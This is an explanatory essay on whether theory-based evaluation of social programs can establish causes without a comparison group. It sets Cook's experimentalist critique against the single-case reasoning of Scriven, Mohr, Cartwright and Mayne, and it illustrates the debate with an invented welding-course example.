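# Can Theory-Based Evaluation Establish Cause and Effect Without a Comparison Group?

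## Program theories, comparison groups and what the dispute is about

In theory-based evaluation, an evaluator judges whether a program works by writing down, step by step, how it should produce its results and then gathering evidence on whether each step took place. Governments, foundations and aid agencies use the method to evaluate job training, school reform, neighborhood renewal and other programs. Critics, many of them researchers who run experiments, argue that a program can go to plan and still change nothing, because the same results might have come about without it.

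In an invented example, a charity offers a six-week welding course to 100 unemployed young people, expecting them to attend, learn to weld, apply for jobs and get hired. An evaluator follows all 100 and finds that 60 pass a welding test at the end and 50 have jobs six months later. Every step in the plan happened. Now suppose the evaluator also follows 100 similar young people in the same town who never took the course, and finds that 50 of them have jobs too. The average effect of the course on employment is therefore zero.

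Careful work on the trainees alone would never have turned this up. The attendance sheets, test scores and payslips are all accurate; the missing fact concerns people who were never on the course. (The example leaves out chance. In a real study with two groups of this size, a finding of no difference would still leave room for a true effect of up to about 14 percentage points either way.)

The charity's account of how the course leads to jobs is its program theory, also called a theory of change. The steps in that account, from the money and instructors to the jobs, form the causal chain. The European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a guide for people who assess regional spending, divides the evaluator's work into a conceptual part, stating the theory, and an empirical part, testing it.

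Real program theories have more than four steps. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, the Harvard evaluation scholar Carol Weiss divided a job-training program for disadvantaged youth into fifteen. Young people have to hear about the training and sign up, trainers have to turn up regularly and teach well, jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to be supportive, and the new workers have to stay. Any step can fail, and an evaluator who watches all of them can see which one did. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a blog post on an article she wrote in 1997, quotes her distinction between how staff carry out a program and how participants respond to it. For example, the welding course could run on schedule with excellent instructors without any of the participants learning to weld.

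Without any outside comparison, the method is best at finding a break in the chain. If only five of the 100 trainees had learned to weld, welding skill could not explain 50 jobs. But the course might still have helped in some other way. Weiss gives the example of a counseling program, which could work because the counselor offers emotional support, serves as a role model, passes on practical information about jobs, or refers the client elsewhere. She advises evaluators to follow several chains at once and to drop one only when the evidence along it runs out.

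### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe how the 100 trainees would have fared without the course, so the 50 jobs among the untrained serve as an estimate. Evaluators call the unobserved outcome the counterfactual and the untrained group a comparison group. *Test, learn, adapt*, a blog post from J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, uses nearly the same example, a soft-skills course whose graduates might have found jobs anyway.

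The estimate depends on how similar the two groups are. Suppose the evaluator had instead picked 100 young people who heard about the welding course but didn't sign up, and that only 35 of them found work. The course would seem to add 15 jobs. But the people who signed up may have been keener or healthier, or may have had someone to mind their children, and any of these would have helped them find work even without the course. This error is called selection bias, and it arises when the people who get a program already differed from those who don't.

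Random assignment deals with this problem by taking the choice away from everyone. If 200 people apply for 100 places, the charity can draw lots. Keenness and every other trait, including those nobody measured, will then be about equally common among winners and losers. In *Randomized Experiments in Education*, Cook argues that this gives the best available estimate of what would have happened to the treated group without the program. He also grants that a lottery makes the groups equal only in probability, and only at the start, since people may later drop out of one group faster than the other. J-PAL adds that staff have to stick to the draw, and that the losers must not behave differently because researchers are watching them or because they expect a place next year.

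When evaluators can't assign places by lot, they often build a matched group. For each trainee, they look for someone of the same age, schooling and work history who did not take the course, or they use propensity score matching, a statistical technique that matches on many characteristics together. The *Magenta Book*, the UK central government's evaluation handbook, says that matching needs rich data on both groups, and that the results will be biased if an unrecorded trait affects both who joins and how they fare. For example, two young men with identical school records may differ in how badly they want a job. A third option is to use a cut-off. If the charity admits everyone who scores above 70 on an entry test, the evaluator can compare applicants who scored 71 with applicants who scored 69, provided nobody could manipulate the score.

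Real job training programs do only a little better than the zero-effect course. Weiss estimates that, in the best cases, they raise the employment rate by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. She cites a welfare-to-work program in San Diego that policy circles hailed as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of the control group had jobs. Some of that gap later faded. If the welding course did as well as San Diego's and 50 trainees found work, about 44 of them would have found it without the course. An evaluator who saw only the trainees could not tell whether the course had added 6 jobs, all 50, or none.

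A small-n evaluation has too few units for a statistical comparison, often only one. A unit is anything that could get the program or go without it separately from the others, so a change in a country's tariffs may affect millions of people and still be a single case. White and Phillips (2012), writing for a funder of impact evaluations in developing countries, give two more examples: an advocacy campaign aimed at national policy and an effort to strengthen one organization.

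They also think evaluators sometimes give up on comparison groups too early. If everybody is entitled to a program, an evaluator can encourage a random subset of people to take it up and compare them with the rest. If withholding help would be unethical, the evaluator can compare the new program with whatever people normally get.

### Where the approach came from

The European Commission guide traces the idea to the evaluation researcher Edward Suchman in 1967. Weiss urged evaluators to adopt it in a 1972 textbook, and Huey-Tsyh Chen and Peter Rossi developed it through the 1980s as "theory-driven evaluation". For a long time few people acted on the advice. Weiss later recalled in The Evaluation Exchange, a Harvard periodical, that after these early calls evaluators "went about their business in accustomed ways".

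The kind of program that needed evaluating had changed. American foundations had begun to pay for "comprehensive community initiatives", which tried to improve a poor neighborhood's schools, health care, housing, social services and economy all at once. Residents helped run the initiatives. Shelterforce (1996), a magazine about community development, counted as many as 50 of them, up from a handful in the late 1980s. Their funders and directors met at a roundtable of the Aspen Institute, a policy organization, and in 1995 the institute published *New Approaches to Evaluating Community Initiatives*, which contains Weiss's paper on job training and its fifteen steps.

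These initiatives were hard to evaluate with experiments. There were few neighborhoods to compare, and nobody knew how many years the results would take. Each community also chose its own mix of activities as it went along, so there was no fixed treatment to assign. Weiss thought local statistics such as crime, school attendance and unemployment were a poor substitute on their own. Figures for a whole neighborhood barely change when a program reaches a small fraction of its residents, and when they do change, the cause may be a factory closing or new families arriving. She proposed following the small steps between activities and results, which would make it "more plausible" that the program was responsible.

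She later made a stronger claim in The Evaluation Exchange. She wrote that where random assignment is impossible, evaluators can claim "a reasonable approximation of causal explanation" if they show that a program moved through its expected steps and that participants responded as expected at each one. The welding course meets both conditions, but its average effect is zero, so the claim is too strong as a general rule. It may hold for programs whose results would rarely occur without the program.

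### Three positions under one name

People who argue about theory-based evaluation often have different practices in mind. Some evaluators both test a program theory and use a comparison group. *Theory-based impact evaluation*, by Howard White, lists a credible counterfactual among its six principles for applying the method. In the welding case, such an evaluator would give the welding test to both groups. If 60 of the untrained people also passed, the course taught its trainees nothing they could not have picked up elsewhere. If only ten of the untrained people passed, the course did teach welding, and the problem is further along the chain. Perhaps local employers don't need welders. Either result is compatible with a zero effect, but the charity should respond differently to each. Cook does not object to this practice and would like experiments to use more theory.

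Other evaluators use no comparison group and instead test the program theory against rival explanations, in which the program was not the cause of the outcome, or not the main one. For the 50 jobs, the rivals might include a new supermarket, a seasonal upturn, another charity's placement service, or the motivation of the people who enrolled. The evaluator looks for evidence that would distinguish between the program theory and its rivals, such as whether the trainees got jobs as welders or as shelf-stackers, and whether hiring rose across the whole town in the same month.

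White and Phillips find this procedure at the core of several small-n methods. The evaluator sets out the theory of change and other causal hypotheses, then collects evidence on all of them to establish the cause beyond reasonable doubt. The UK Government handbook likewise requires theory-based evaluators to rule out alternative causes before claiming an impact. *The Rigor of Case-Based Causal Analysis*, a paper from the World Bank's evaluation group, goes further and treats as a myth the idea that causal claims require large samples and counterfactual comparisons.

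Another practice is to treat a program theory as confirmed because the data match it. Cook says some foundations and scholars promoted theory-based evaluation in this form around 2000. The evaluator studies only the people who got the program, shows that the predicted steps occurred in the predicted order, and takes the match as validation, without having to reject other explanations. Few evaluators would explicitly endorse this. Weiss's "reasonable approximation" comes close, since it requires expected steps and expected responses but doesn't mention rival explanations. Her 1995 paper was more cautious and listed competing theories of youth unemployment, including a shortage of decent entry-level jobs and a lack of transportation or child care.

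Few people object to combining a program theory with a comparison group. The dispute is about whether an evaluator without a comparison group can establish a cause by ruling out rival explanations, and whether a match between theory and data is enough by itself to establish one. Cook is skeptical of both claims, for reasons that go well beyond the welding example, though he accepts that careful case studies can remove some of the uncertainty about a cause. The disagreement is partly about different versions of theory-based evaluation. Cook criticizes a version that ignores rival explanations, while the British handbook describes one that must address them.

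### Contribution, size and repetition

The word "works" also causes confusion. A funder may want to know whether the program contributed to an outcome at all, how much it added, or whether it would have the same effect elsewhere. These questions need different evidence.

An evaluator makes a contribution claim by saying that a program was one of the causes of an outcome, without estimating how much it added. Evaluators who use theory-based methods without a comparison group usually aim to make this kind of claim. According to the UK Government handbook, such methods can confirm that a program had an effect in the desired direction, but they do not precisely estimate the size of the effect.

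The amount a program added is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program, so stating it requires some estimate of the counterfactual. A program can contribute to some people's success and still have no average effect. Suppose the welding course got ten people jobs they would otherwise have missed, while ten others lost openings that came up when they were in class. An evaluator who traced the ten successes would be right to say that the course contributed to them, but the average effect would be zero. A funder choosing between this course and another use of the money needs to know the average effect, whereas someone asking whether a particular campaign helped to pass a law may need to know only whether it contributed.

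Randomized trials also leave open whether a program would work again. Cook concedes that experiments cover a limited time and place, and usually only schools that agree to take part. If the welding course had raised employment in a port with a busy shipyard, its success in a farming town would still depend on whether anyone there hires welders. Local demand for welders is a link in the causal chain, so an evaluator who has written the chain down knows to check it before the charity rents a workshop. Even so, Weiss warned that unmeasured conditions may have produced part of a local success, and the next town may lack them.

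## Why experimentalists say a confirmed theory is not enough

Thomas Cook, a professor at Northwestern University, published the experimentalists' case as a short chapter in 2000 and restated it in full two years later in his working paper on school experiments. He likes program theory, and two of his own randomized school studies are subtitled "A theory-based evaluation". But he rejects treating a match between theory and data as proof that a program worked. He lists six problems with this and considers the last the biggest.

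### Several theories, most of them too neat

The first problem is that the theory behind a program is not always explicit. Cook found this when he worked with the developer of a school reform program to write down its theory, which he could have spelled out in several ways. Staff may also disagree about the theory. Weiss imagines a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection and whose supervisor wants children to know their numbers and colors before anyone praises them.

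An evaluator with several theories can wait for the data and keep whichever one fits. Suppose 60 of the welding trainees learn to weld but hardly any get welding jobs. The charity can reply that the course was really about confidence. If confidence hasn't risen either, it can credit the instructor's reference letter. Any of these explanations could be true, but the results don't test a theory that someone picked after seeing them.

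Weiss's advice to follow several chains at once addresses this problem if the evaluator writes them all down at the start. A diagram from her 1972 textbook, which she reprinted in a 1997 chapter, lays out the chains for a program in which teachers visit pupils' homes to improve the pupils' reading. The teacher may come to understand the family's culture and teach in terms the child finds comfortable. The parents may learn what the school expects and start helping with homework. Or the visit may reveal a health problem, and the child gets treatment. An evaluator can check each chain separately. In *Which Links in Which Theories Shall We Evaluate?*, Weiss discussed practical questions such as how many theories to consider and which links are worth the cost of studying.

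Testing several theories against each other answers the charge that the evaluator picked a theory to suit the data. But all the theories in the diagram begin with the visit, so evidence that favors one over another only shows how the visits helped, if they helped. Children also read better after a year because they are a year older and have spent it in school, and the comparison doesn't test that explanation unless the evaluator includes it.

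Cook also complains that program theories are too linear. They rarely include feedback loops, or outside conditions that strengthen or weaken the program's influence, and he finds them "a little bit too neat for our chaotic world". Patricia Rogers, in *Reflections Ten Years On* (2007), a commentary on Weiss's 1997 chapter, found that this problem was still common. Many organizations had settled on a diagram of about five boxes in a row, from inputs to impacts, joined by unlabeled arrows that didn't explain how one box led to the next. In many cases, she wrote, the evaluators simply checked whether each box had happened.

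Evaluators can improve their diagrams by including feedback loops. Weiss had already described such loops in the community initiatives of the 1990s, whose sponsors hoped that early, visible successes would raise expectations and so lead to more success. She also pointed out less welcome loops, in which a mother who gets a job may leave her children with a neglectful relative, or a father who becomes a community leader may lose interest in family life.

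Adding feedback loops makes a theory more realistic but can make it harder to test. Suppose the charity now says that early hires will encourage the remaining trainees and early rejections will discourage them. The theory would then fit whether employment sped up or stalled, unless the charity said in advance which loop should be stronger.

Cook himself gives a reason not to make too much of the complaint about neatness. He reports that the education researchers Cronbach and Snow looked for teaching methods whose effects varied with the type of student or teacher, and found few dependable cases. The world may be simpler than theorists suppose, or the statistical tests may have been too weak; Cook leaves this open. He adds that policymakers often can't give different treatments to different people anyway, so the complications that matter most to them are the ones that turn a benefit into a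 harm.

### Deadlines and measures

Few program theories state how long each step should take. Cook points out that without a stated timeline, nobody can tell whether a step that hasn't happened yet ever will. Suppose only 20 of the 100 trainees have jobs after six months. The charity can say that local firms hire in the spring and, when spring passes, that employers need time to learn about the course.

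If the theory doesn't say when trainees should find jobs, jobs at three months and jobs at three years would both support it, and no date would count against it. Success after a long wait is also weaker evidence, since many unemployed 20-year-olds will find some kind of work within three years whether or not they can weld. If the charity predicts in advance that at least 40 trainees will have jobs by six months, the theory can fail. But evaluators could still conclude little from a correct prediction unless they knew how many of the trainees would have been working by then without the training.

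Even when a trial finds no effect, Cook observes, the program's advocates suggest that another outcome measure or another group of people would have shown one. Researchers can test those suggestions until the untested conditions are so narrow that the program wouldn't be worth much even if it worked under them. Many studies can therefore gradually discredit a loose theory, if someone keeps paying for them. A single theory-based evaluation that sets no deadlines for the expected effects is unlikely to get that far.

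Measurement causes a similar ambiguity. If a step seems not to have happened, the theory may be wrong or the measure may be bad. Attendance is easy to measure, but other steps are harder. Weiss gives the example of finding out whether caseworkers have come to see themselves as advocates for their clients or still act as enforcers of agency rules.

Measurement error causes the most trouble for theories with long causal chains. Weiss's job-training theory has fifteen steps. Suppose all fifteen happened, but each measure had a 10 percent chance of missing its step. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one step would appear not to have happened is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 percent. An evaluator who rejected the theory whenever a step appeared to be missing would therefore reject a correct theory about four times out of five. Weiss admitted in her 1997 chapter that, with so many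 variables, measurement error makes it hard to detect real connections between them.

Cook thinks careful researchers can protect themselves from this problem by developing more reliable measures. Experiments have the same problem, since an experimenter with a poor employment survey can also miss a real effect.

### Early steps and late ones

Many evaluations end before the final outcomes are due. Cook says that supporters of a program then cite the confirmed early steps as a reason to keep it, arguing that it might prove effective if the later steps were measured. This argument could protect an ineffective program from cancellation as easily as one that needs more time to work.

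Weiss's 1997 chapter describes CATCH, an American school program meant to reduce children's risk of heart disease. One published analysis of its classroom lessons looked at whether the children knew more about food, felt able to choose better food and intended to eat it. These are steps toward a healthier diet, but a child can take all three and still eat badly. Rogers says that many health campaigns rest entirely on the theory that better knowledge changes attitudes and therefore behavior, a theory she calls discredited. An evaluation could confirm every year that such a campaign improved people's knowledge, even if it never changed their habits.

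Weiss replies that other research has sometimes already established the last link in the chain. Evaluators of programs that help people stop smoking check whether participants stop rather than waiting decades to count deaths, because, as Weiss notes, researchers long ago proved that quitting reduces illness and death. This is a good answer where such research exists, but only for the last link. Smokers also quit without help, so the evaluator still has to find out whether the program was responsible. The welding charity can't use this answer at all, because no body of research shows that a young person who can weld will get a job in any given town.

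Evaluators learn more from a failed early step in a program's theory than from a successful one. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, describe an English program called Helping Handwriting Shine, in which pupils spent eight weeks practicing fine motor control. This was supposed to make their handwriting faster and more automatic, freeing their attention for what they were writing. Two experiments found no detectable improvement in either writing quality or handwriting speed. Sims and colleagues argue that a smaller study of speed alone could have found the problem sooner and at lower cost. If speed had improved, though, evaluators would still have had to check whether the pupils wrote anything better.

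### When the wrong theory fits

Cook's fifth problem is that many causal models can usually fit the same data. The welding course, where 60 of the 100 trainees learn to weld and 50 find jobs, illustrates how serious this problem can be. Suppose that half the trainees are highly motivated and half are not. Of the motivated ones, 90 percent learn to weld and 80 percent find jobs. Of the others, 30 percent learn to weld and 20 percent find jobs. Learning to weld doesn't affect anyone's chance of finding a job, so a motivated trainee has an 80 percent chance whether or not she can weld.

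| Trainees | Learned to weld | Of these, found jobs | Did not learn | Of these, found jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 motivated | 45 | 36 (80%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| 50 less motivated | 15 | 3 (20%) | 35 | 7 (20%) |
| All 100 | 60 | 39 (65%) | 40 | 11 (27.5%) |

An evaluator who doesn't know which trainees are motivated sees only the bottom row, where 65 percent of the people who learned to weld found jobs, compared with 27.5 percent of those who didn't learn. The gap arises because 45 of the 60 learners are motivated, but only 5 of the 40 non-learners are.

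The false theory passes every check. The trainees took the course, most of them learned to weld, and those who learned were more than twice as likely to find work. The events also came in the right order, with the welding test before the jobs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this wide would appear in fewer than one in a thousand studies if learners and non-learners had the same prospects. A larger group of trainees would make the evaluator more confident in the same wrong answer.

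Cook advises testing several competing models against each other, which is close to what Weiss recommends. That would work here if the evaluator had measured motivation at the start. She could then compare learners with non-learners within each of the first two rows, find no difference, and drop the theory that welding skill gets people jobs.

To do that she has to think of motivation and then measure it well. Suppose interviewers rate each applicant as motivated or unmotivated and are right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to who learns or who gets hired. Among the people rated motivated, about 75 percent of the learners and 42 percent of the non-learners would find jobs. Among those rated unmotivated, about 46 percent of the learners and 22 percent of the non-learners would. Most of the false effect remains even though the evaluator has identified the right rival explanation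 and adjusted for it.

### The missing counterfactual

Cook calls the lack of a valid counterfactual the biggest problem. It would remain even if an evaluator had solved the other five. Suppose the interviewers had judged motivation perfectly and the evaluator had correctly concluded that welding skill made no difference. She would still not know whether the course made a difference, because all 100 trainees attended it and it might have helped them in another way, such as by getting them used to turning up at eight in the morning.

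Perhaps only 60 percent of the motivated trainees and 10 percent of the others would have found work without the course. That makes 35 jobs, so the course added 15. Or perhaps 80 percent and 20 percent would have found work without it, in which case the course added none. The table above would be the same in both cases. Cook concludes that it is "impossible to decide" whether such data result from the program or would have come about anyway.

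"Impossible" is right for the jobs but too strong for the welding. Hardly anyone learns to weld without being taught, so if a complete beginner can do it after six weeks of lessons, an evaluator can credit the lessons without studying a comparison group. But people find and lose jobs for many reasons, and school grades, crime and most other outcomes that funders care about also change for many reasons. The counterfactual therefore tends to be easiest to guess at the start of the causal chain and hardest at the end, where it matters most.

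Cook mentions one way to do without a comparison group, which he attributes to the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven. The evaluator predicts a pattern of outcomes so distinctive that only the program could have produced it. This requires a well-validated theory and good measurement, and Cook considers a comparison group safer. He also grants that a careful case study may occasionally remove all doubt about a cause, though it is hard to know when one has.

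Weiss acknowledged in 1997 that an evaluation of this kind "cannot rule out all the threats to validity". Competing theories, firm deadlines and better measures make evaluators more likely to catch a wrong theory, but they don't show how many of the trainees would have found work on their own.

Rogers sees three ways for evaluators to respond. They can give up on proving causes and use program theory only to improve programs. They can combine it with another method of establishing causes, as Cook wants. Or they can use the theory to make predictions that might fail and test them without an experiment, using differences in how a program runs from place to place. She cites work on how security cameras in parking lots might reduce car theft. The cameras could help the police catch thieves, or they could scare thieves away. If they work by helping the police catch thieves, thefts should fall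 most in the lots where the cameras lead to arrests.

This third approach is a stricter test of a theory than checking a row of boxes one by one. But it also reintroduces a comparison, between places with more of the program and places with less, and so the risk of selection bias. If cameras lead to many arrests in one parking lot, the reason may just be a more active police force nearby.

### Theory inside the experiment

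Cook's solution is to put the theory inside an experiment, because he thinks a randomized experiment by itself describes what a package of activities did but explains very little. He says it becomes explanatory if researchers choose treatments that distinguish between theories, measure the steps between cause and effect, or find that the effects vary systematically across people and places. He even sympathizes with critics who would rather have biased answers to big explanatory questions than unbiased answers to small descriptive ones. He calls for "No more black box experiments", meaning experiments that record only what went in and what came out. In *Sciencephobia*, an Education Next article for general readers, he urged his fellow experimenters to say openly that their studies would improve if they paid more attention to program theory and to how schools actually carry out a reform.

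The lottery for 100 places among 200 applicants illustrates what the combination offers. Suppose that 10 of the losers learn to weld elsewhere and 50 of the losers find jobs. Because the lottery decided who was offered lessons, researchers can fairly test the first link in the theory, and they find that the course produced about 50 extra welders. They can't test the next link, from welding to jobs, in the same way. The lottery didn't decide who learned to weld, so comparing learners with non-learners still mixes up the effects of welding skill and motivation. Cook thinks researchers should do this second analysis anyway, as long as they label it as more tentative than the first.

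But the lottery does provide a check on it. If being able to weld raised a person's chance of a job by 37.5 percentage points, as the bottom row of the table suggests, then 50 extra welders should have meant about 19 extra jobs, but there were none. Either the skill is worth much less than it seemed, or the course did some harm that canceled out the benefit, perhaps by using up six weeks that the trainees could have spent looking for work.

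Cook later conceded more. Scriven (2006), in *In this Issue*, said a new paper by Cook went "a long way towards defining a compromise" in what Scriven called the causal wars. *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met if single random assignment experiments* (Cook, 2018) then listed what must hold before a single experiment deserves to be called a gold standard. Careful researchers can handle most of the assumptions about randomization and statistics, but those about what the experiment compared and what its measures mean are harder. For example, a program tends to look more effective when its participants are compared with people who get nothing new than when they are compared with people who get an alternative.

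This helps theory-based evaluators less than it might seem. Cook asked whether an experiment guarantees a correct answer and, for lack of space, left out whether it works better than the alternatives. Some items on his list, such as whether a test measures what its name suggests, are just as much of a problem for an evaluator who has only a program theory.

Sims and colleagues, who run education trials themselves, report that in trials commissioned by two large funders, one American and one English, the median 95 percent confidence interval was 0.24 standard deviations wide. A standard deviation measures how spread out pupils' scores are. The typical effect on a broad test was only about 0.10 standard deviations, so most such trials can't establish which of two programs is better, and many can't establish whether a program works at all. Sims and colleagues would like researchers to use randomized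 experiments mainly to test theories, with narrower outcome measures that are more likely to pick up an effect.

For decisions about programs that schools already use widely, these experimentalists often prefer to drop random assignment but keep a large comparison group. They cite a study of 14 English primary school programs in which matched comparison groups came close to the experimental results, with a typical bias of 0.03 standard deviations. They also warn that this success depends partly on good data, and that such methods have done less well in job training. Schools have years of test scores for every pupil, while a charity that recruits unemployed young people is unlikely to have comparable data.

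## How a cause might be established in a single case

An evaluator who can't build a good matched group can still investigate what caused one particular event, which doesn't require a second group of people. Suppose one of the 50 trainees with jobs now works at a shipyard. To find out whether the welding course helped him get the job, the evaluator can talk to him, his instructor and his foreman, read the shipyard's files, and ask who else was hiring that month.

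Mechanics, doctors and juries reach conclusions in much the same way, and their conclusions are often justified. The best arguments for doing without a comparison group start from how they reason.

### Suspects and their traces

Scriven (2008), in *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology* (RCT stands for randomized controlled trial), turns the detective's reasoning into a general procedure. He assumes that everything on the scale of human affairs has a cause. The evaluator lists everything known to cause the kind of outcome she is studying. Beside each possible cause, she writes the traces it would leave, meaning the events that must come before or alongside the outcome if that cause was at work. She then looks for these traces and strikes out every cause whose traces are incomplete. She concludes that the remaining cause, or both if two remain, produced the outcome.

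Scriven gives an example from his own work on aid to extremely poor farmers in East Africa. After the aid arrived, the farmers became much better off and stayed that way for a few years. He and his colleagues checked more than a dozen other possible causes. For example, money from the government or another charity might finally have reached the villages, or relatives might have found good jobs elsewhere and sent money home. Other possibilities were higher milk prices, good weather, and better feed or veterinary medicine coming on the market. Scriven says this checking takes a lot of systematic effort but no sophisticated statistics.

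Ruling out rival explanations is also harder than it looks. Suppose an evaluator rules out twelve rivals and is 95 percent sure about each one. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she is right about all twelve is 0.95¹², or 54 percent. A rival that she wrongly ruled out may have caused only part of the result, in which case the aid still helped, or it may have caused all of it.

The true cause may not be on the evaluator's list of possible causes. Scriven admits that an evaluator studying a new kind of effect can't be certain her list is complete, and advises her to work with the list she has and extend it when necessary. This advice works better for a mechanic, who will soon find out if the car still overheats, than for an evaluator, who may never learn that she overlooked a cause.

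Scriven argues that randomized trials rely on elimination too. People in a social program usually know they are in it, and this knowledge may change how they behave, so the experimenter still has to rule it out as an explanation. He is right, but random assignment also deals with prior differences that nobody thought to list, which elimination can't do.

Scriven also points out that scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without a randomized trial on people. But they did so by comparing thousands of smokers with nonsmokers, so the example shows that researchers can sometimes do without random assignment, not that they can do without a comparison group. His example of emergency aid is more convincing. If people have no food and a program feeds them, he says, showing that they benefited is no harder than showing that mortar shells killed fifty soldiers.

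Besides ruling out rival causes, the evaluator has to find traces of the program itself, which Scriven in the 1970s called a cause's signature. For example, a mechanic can tell that a stuck thermostat is making an engine overheat by feeling which hoses are hot. Cook calls causes of this kind "signed causes" and requires a well-validated theory and good measurement for them. The mechanic has both, because engineers know how coolant moves through an engine and touch is accurate enough to tell which hoses are hot.

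The evaluator of the welding course has neither. Nobody has worked out how a job that someone got because of the course differs from a job that the same person got because he was determined to find one. In either case, the trainee will probably have a certificate and turn up on time. Even if theory implied that motivation was the thing to look for, an interviewer's rating of it would be too rough to show which cause was responsible.

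Lawrence Mohr anticipated part of this objection in *The Qualitative Method of Impact Analysis* (1999). He wrote that doctors may well have learned the signature of a disease by comparing groups of patients, but a doctor who recognizes it in one patient today isn't comparing anything. A single case can therefore sometimes support a firm conclusion, but only if someone has already worked out the signature, which nobody has done for most social programs.

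Cook and Scriven agreed more than this exchange suggests. In *Converting Perspective to Practice*, his comment on the Cook paper in which he saw a compromise, Scriven (2006) said that he opposed only "RCT imperialism". In October 2008 the two men discussed causation before an audience at Western Michigan University. The published version, *Contemporary Thinking About Causation in Evaluation* (Cook, Scriven and colleagues, 2010), also covers newer methods that sometimes give results comparable to those of randomized experiments. Each man added a postscript to clarify his views.

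### Causing what would have happened anyway

Scriven's second argument is about what the word "cause" means. If an outfielder catches a ball that a teammate behind him would otherwise have caught, the batter would have been out either way, but nobody doubts who made the catch. So something can cause an effect that would have happened without it.

In Mohr's version, a driver has a heart attack, her car hits a tree, and she dies. The autopsy shows that the heart attack killed her. It may also be true that the crash would have killed her if the heart attack hadn't. An investigator who asked only whether she would have lived without the heart attack would answer no, and would wrongly conclude that it didn't cause her death.

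Mohr separates two kinds of causation. One is physical, as when a car knocks over a lamppost. The other concerns what would have been different without the cause, which a comparison group is used to estimate. He argues that an evaluator can establish a physical cause from a single case, and that the physical causes of people's actions are the reasons they act on.

Suppose fewer people die on a town's roads after the police announce a crackdown on speeding. An evaluator could compare the town with a similar one. Mohr suggests surveying local drivers instead or, better still, in addition. The survey could ask how they heard about the crackdown, whether on television, from a friend, or from an officer who ticketed them, and whether they slowed down because they were afraid of getting caught. To conclude that the crackdown caused a particular driver to slow down, the evaluator has to show that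 he was afraid of getting caught, that this fear outweighed his other reasons, that the rest of his behavior fits it, and that he was deliberately keeping to the limit.

A survey of this kind would be useful, but Mohr concedes that conclusions about someone's reasons are usually speculative. He believes that people are often unaware of what motivates them, so the evaluator can't rely on their word alone and may also have to question other people and go through documents.

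Scriven and Mohr are right that a program can cause something that would have happened anyway. But this is a problem for anyone who wants to use their methods to justify a program. Suppose the shipyard hired the trainee because he could weld, and a cannery across the road would have hired him the same week if the shipyard hadn't. The course caused him to get the job he has, but a donor who funded it to reduce unemployment has not reduced it.

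### Cartwright's catalogue of evidence

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2017) argues for studying causes one at a time. She denies that "the program caused the outcome" simply means that the outcome would not have occurred without the program. She also denies that finding out requires a similar case without the program. Juries convict people without comparing the case to an otherwise identical one in which the defendant was absent. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, investigators blamed a seal in one of its rocket boosters. Engineers redesigned the boosters, and another shuttle flew safely less than three years later.

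She is not hostile to randomized trials, but she thinks people misread them. A little algebra explains why. For each person i, write the outcome as

O(i) = a(i) × T(i) + W(i)

where T(i) is 1 if the person gets the program and 0 if not. The term a(i) is the amount the program adds for that person in his or her circumstances, and W(i) stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The average outcome in the program group is the average of a plus the average of W. In the control group it is just the average of W. If the lottery has balanced W between the groups, subtracting one average from the other leaves the average of a.

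If that average is above zero, the program must have helped somebody, but the trial doesn't show whom. Cartwright calls this "Where's Wally?" evidence, because we know Wally is in the picture but not where. The trial also doesn't show how many people the program helped or harmed. A gain of six jobs per 100 people could mean that the course got six people jobs and harmed nobody, or that 20 people gained jobs and 14 lost them. The shipyard trainee therefore can't learn from a trial whether the course got him his job.

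Cartwright divides the evidence for a cause in a single case into indirect and direct. Indirect evidence rules out other causes, as in Scriven's method. Direct evidence concerns the link between the program and the outcome. She lists four kinds of direct evidence and illustrates them with someone who swallows poison, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and survives. The table applies these four kinds to the invented trainee.

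| Kind of evidence | The poisoning | The trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes eliminated | Few people survive this poison, and the patient took no antidote | He had no friends at the shipyard, and nobody else taught him to weld |
| Character of the effect | The symptoms match the amount of poison left in the body | He got the job soon after the course, and it involves welding |
| Symptoms of causation | The vomit contains a lot of poison | The foreman asked him for a test weld before hiring him |
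| Support factors | The patient took the emetic before absorbing too much poison | The shipyard had openings for beginners |
| Intermediate steps | The patient vomited | He learned to weld and applied |

Symptoms of causation are easy to confuse with signs that the program took place. An attendance sheet shows that the trainee went to the course. The test weld is better evidence because the foreman would have had little reason to ask for it if welding skill didn't matter to him.

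Support factors are whatever else has to be in place for the program to work, as a match needs oxygen to light. Cartwright gives the example of smaller school classes, which raised test scores in a Tennessee trial but had disappointing results when California introduced them across the state in 1996. In her simplified account, Tennessee had spare classrooms and trained teachers, and California had too few of either. Someone who had checked for both in California beforehand could have predicted the poor results.

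Many theory-based evaluations look only at intermediate steps, which are just one of the five items in the catalogue. An evaluator who also had the other four would have much stronger grounds for crediting the course.

But the poisoning example contains a hidden comparison. We know that few people survive this poison because other people have swallowed it, and most of them died. They are in effect the comparison group, and without them nobody could say whether the emetic saved the patient or the patient would have survived anyway. This doesn't undermine Cartwright's position, since she wants evaluators to combine local facts with general knowledge. For the trainee, though, the corresponding general knowledge would be how often people like him find work without a course, which the charity doesn't know.

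She also concedes that elimination establishes a cause only if the evaluator has ruled out every other possible cause. She adds that no formula determines how much evidence is enough, and that this is also true of trials once people drop out or get the treatment elsewhere.

### Contribution stories

In 1999 John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, set out contribution analysis, a form of this reasoning that government offices could use. The evaluator draws the causal chain and lists, for each link, the assumptions that have to hold and the risks that could break it. She then gathers evidence and writes a "contribution story", an account of how the program helped bring about the outcome. She looks for weaknesses that a skeptic would find in the story, collects more evidence on them, and revises the story.

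According to Mayne, it is reasonable to claim that the program contributed to the outcome if four conditions are met. The theory must be plausible, the staff must have carried out the activities, and the chain of expected results must have occurred. The evaluator must also have examined the other influences on the outcome, and either shown that they didn't matter much or acknowledged their share.

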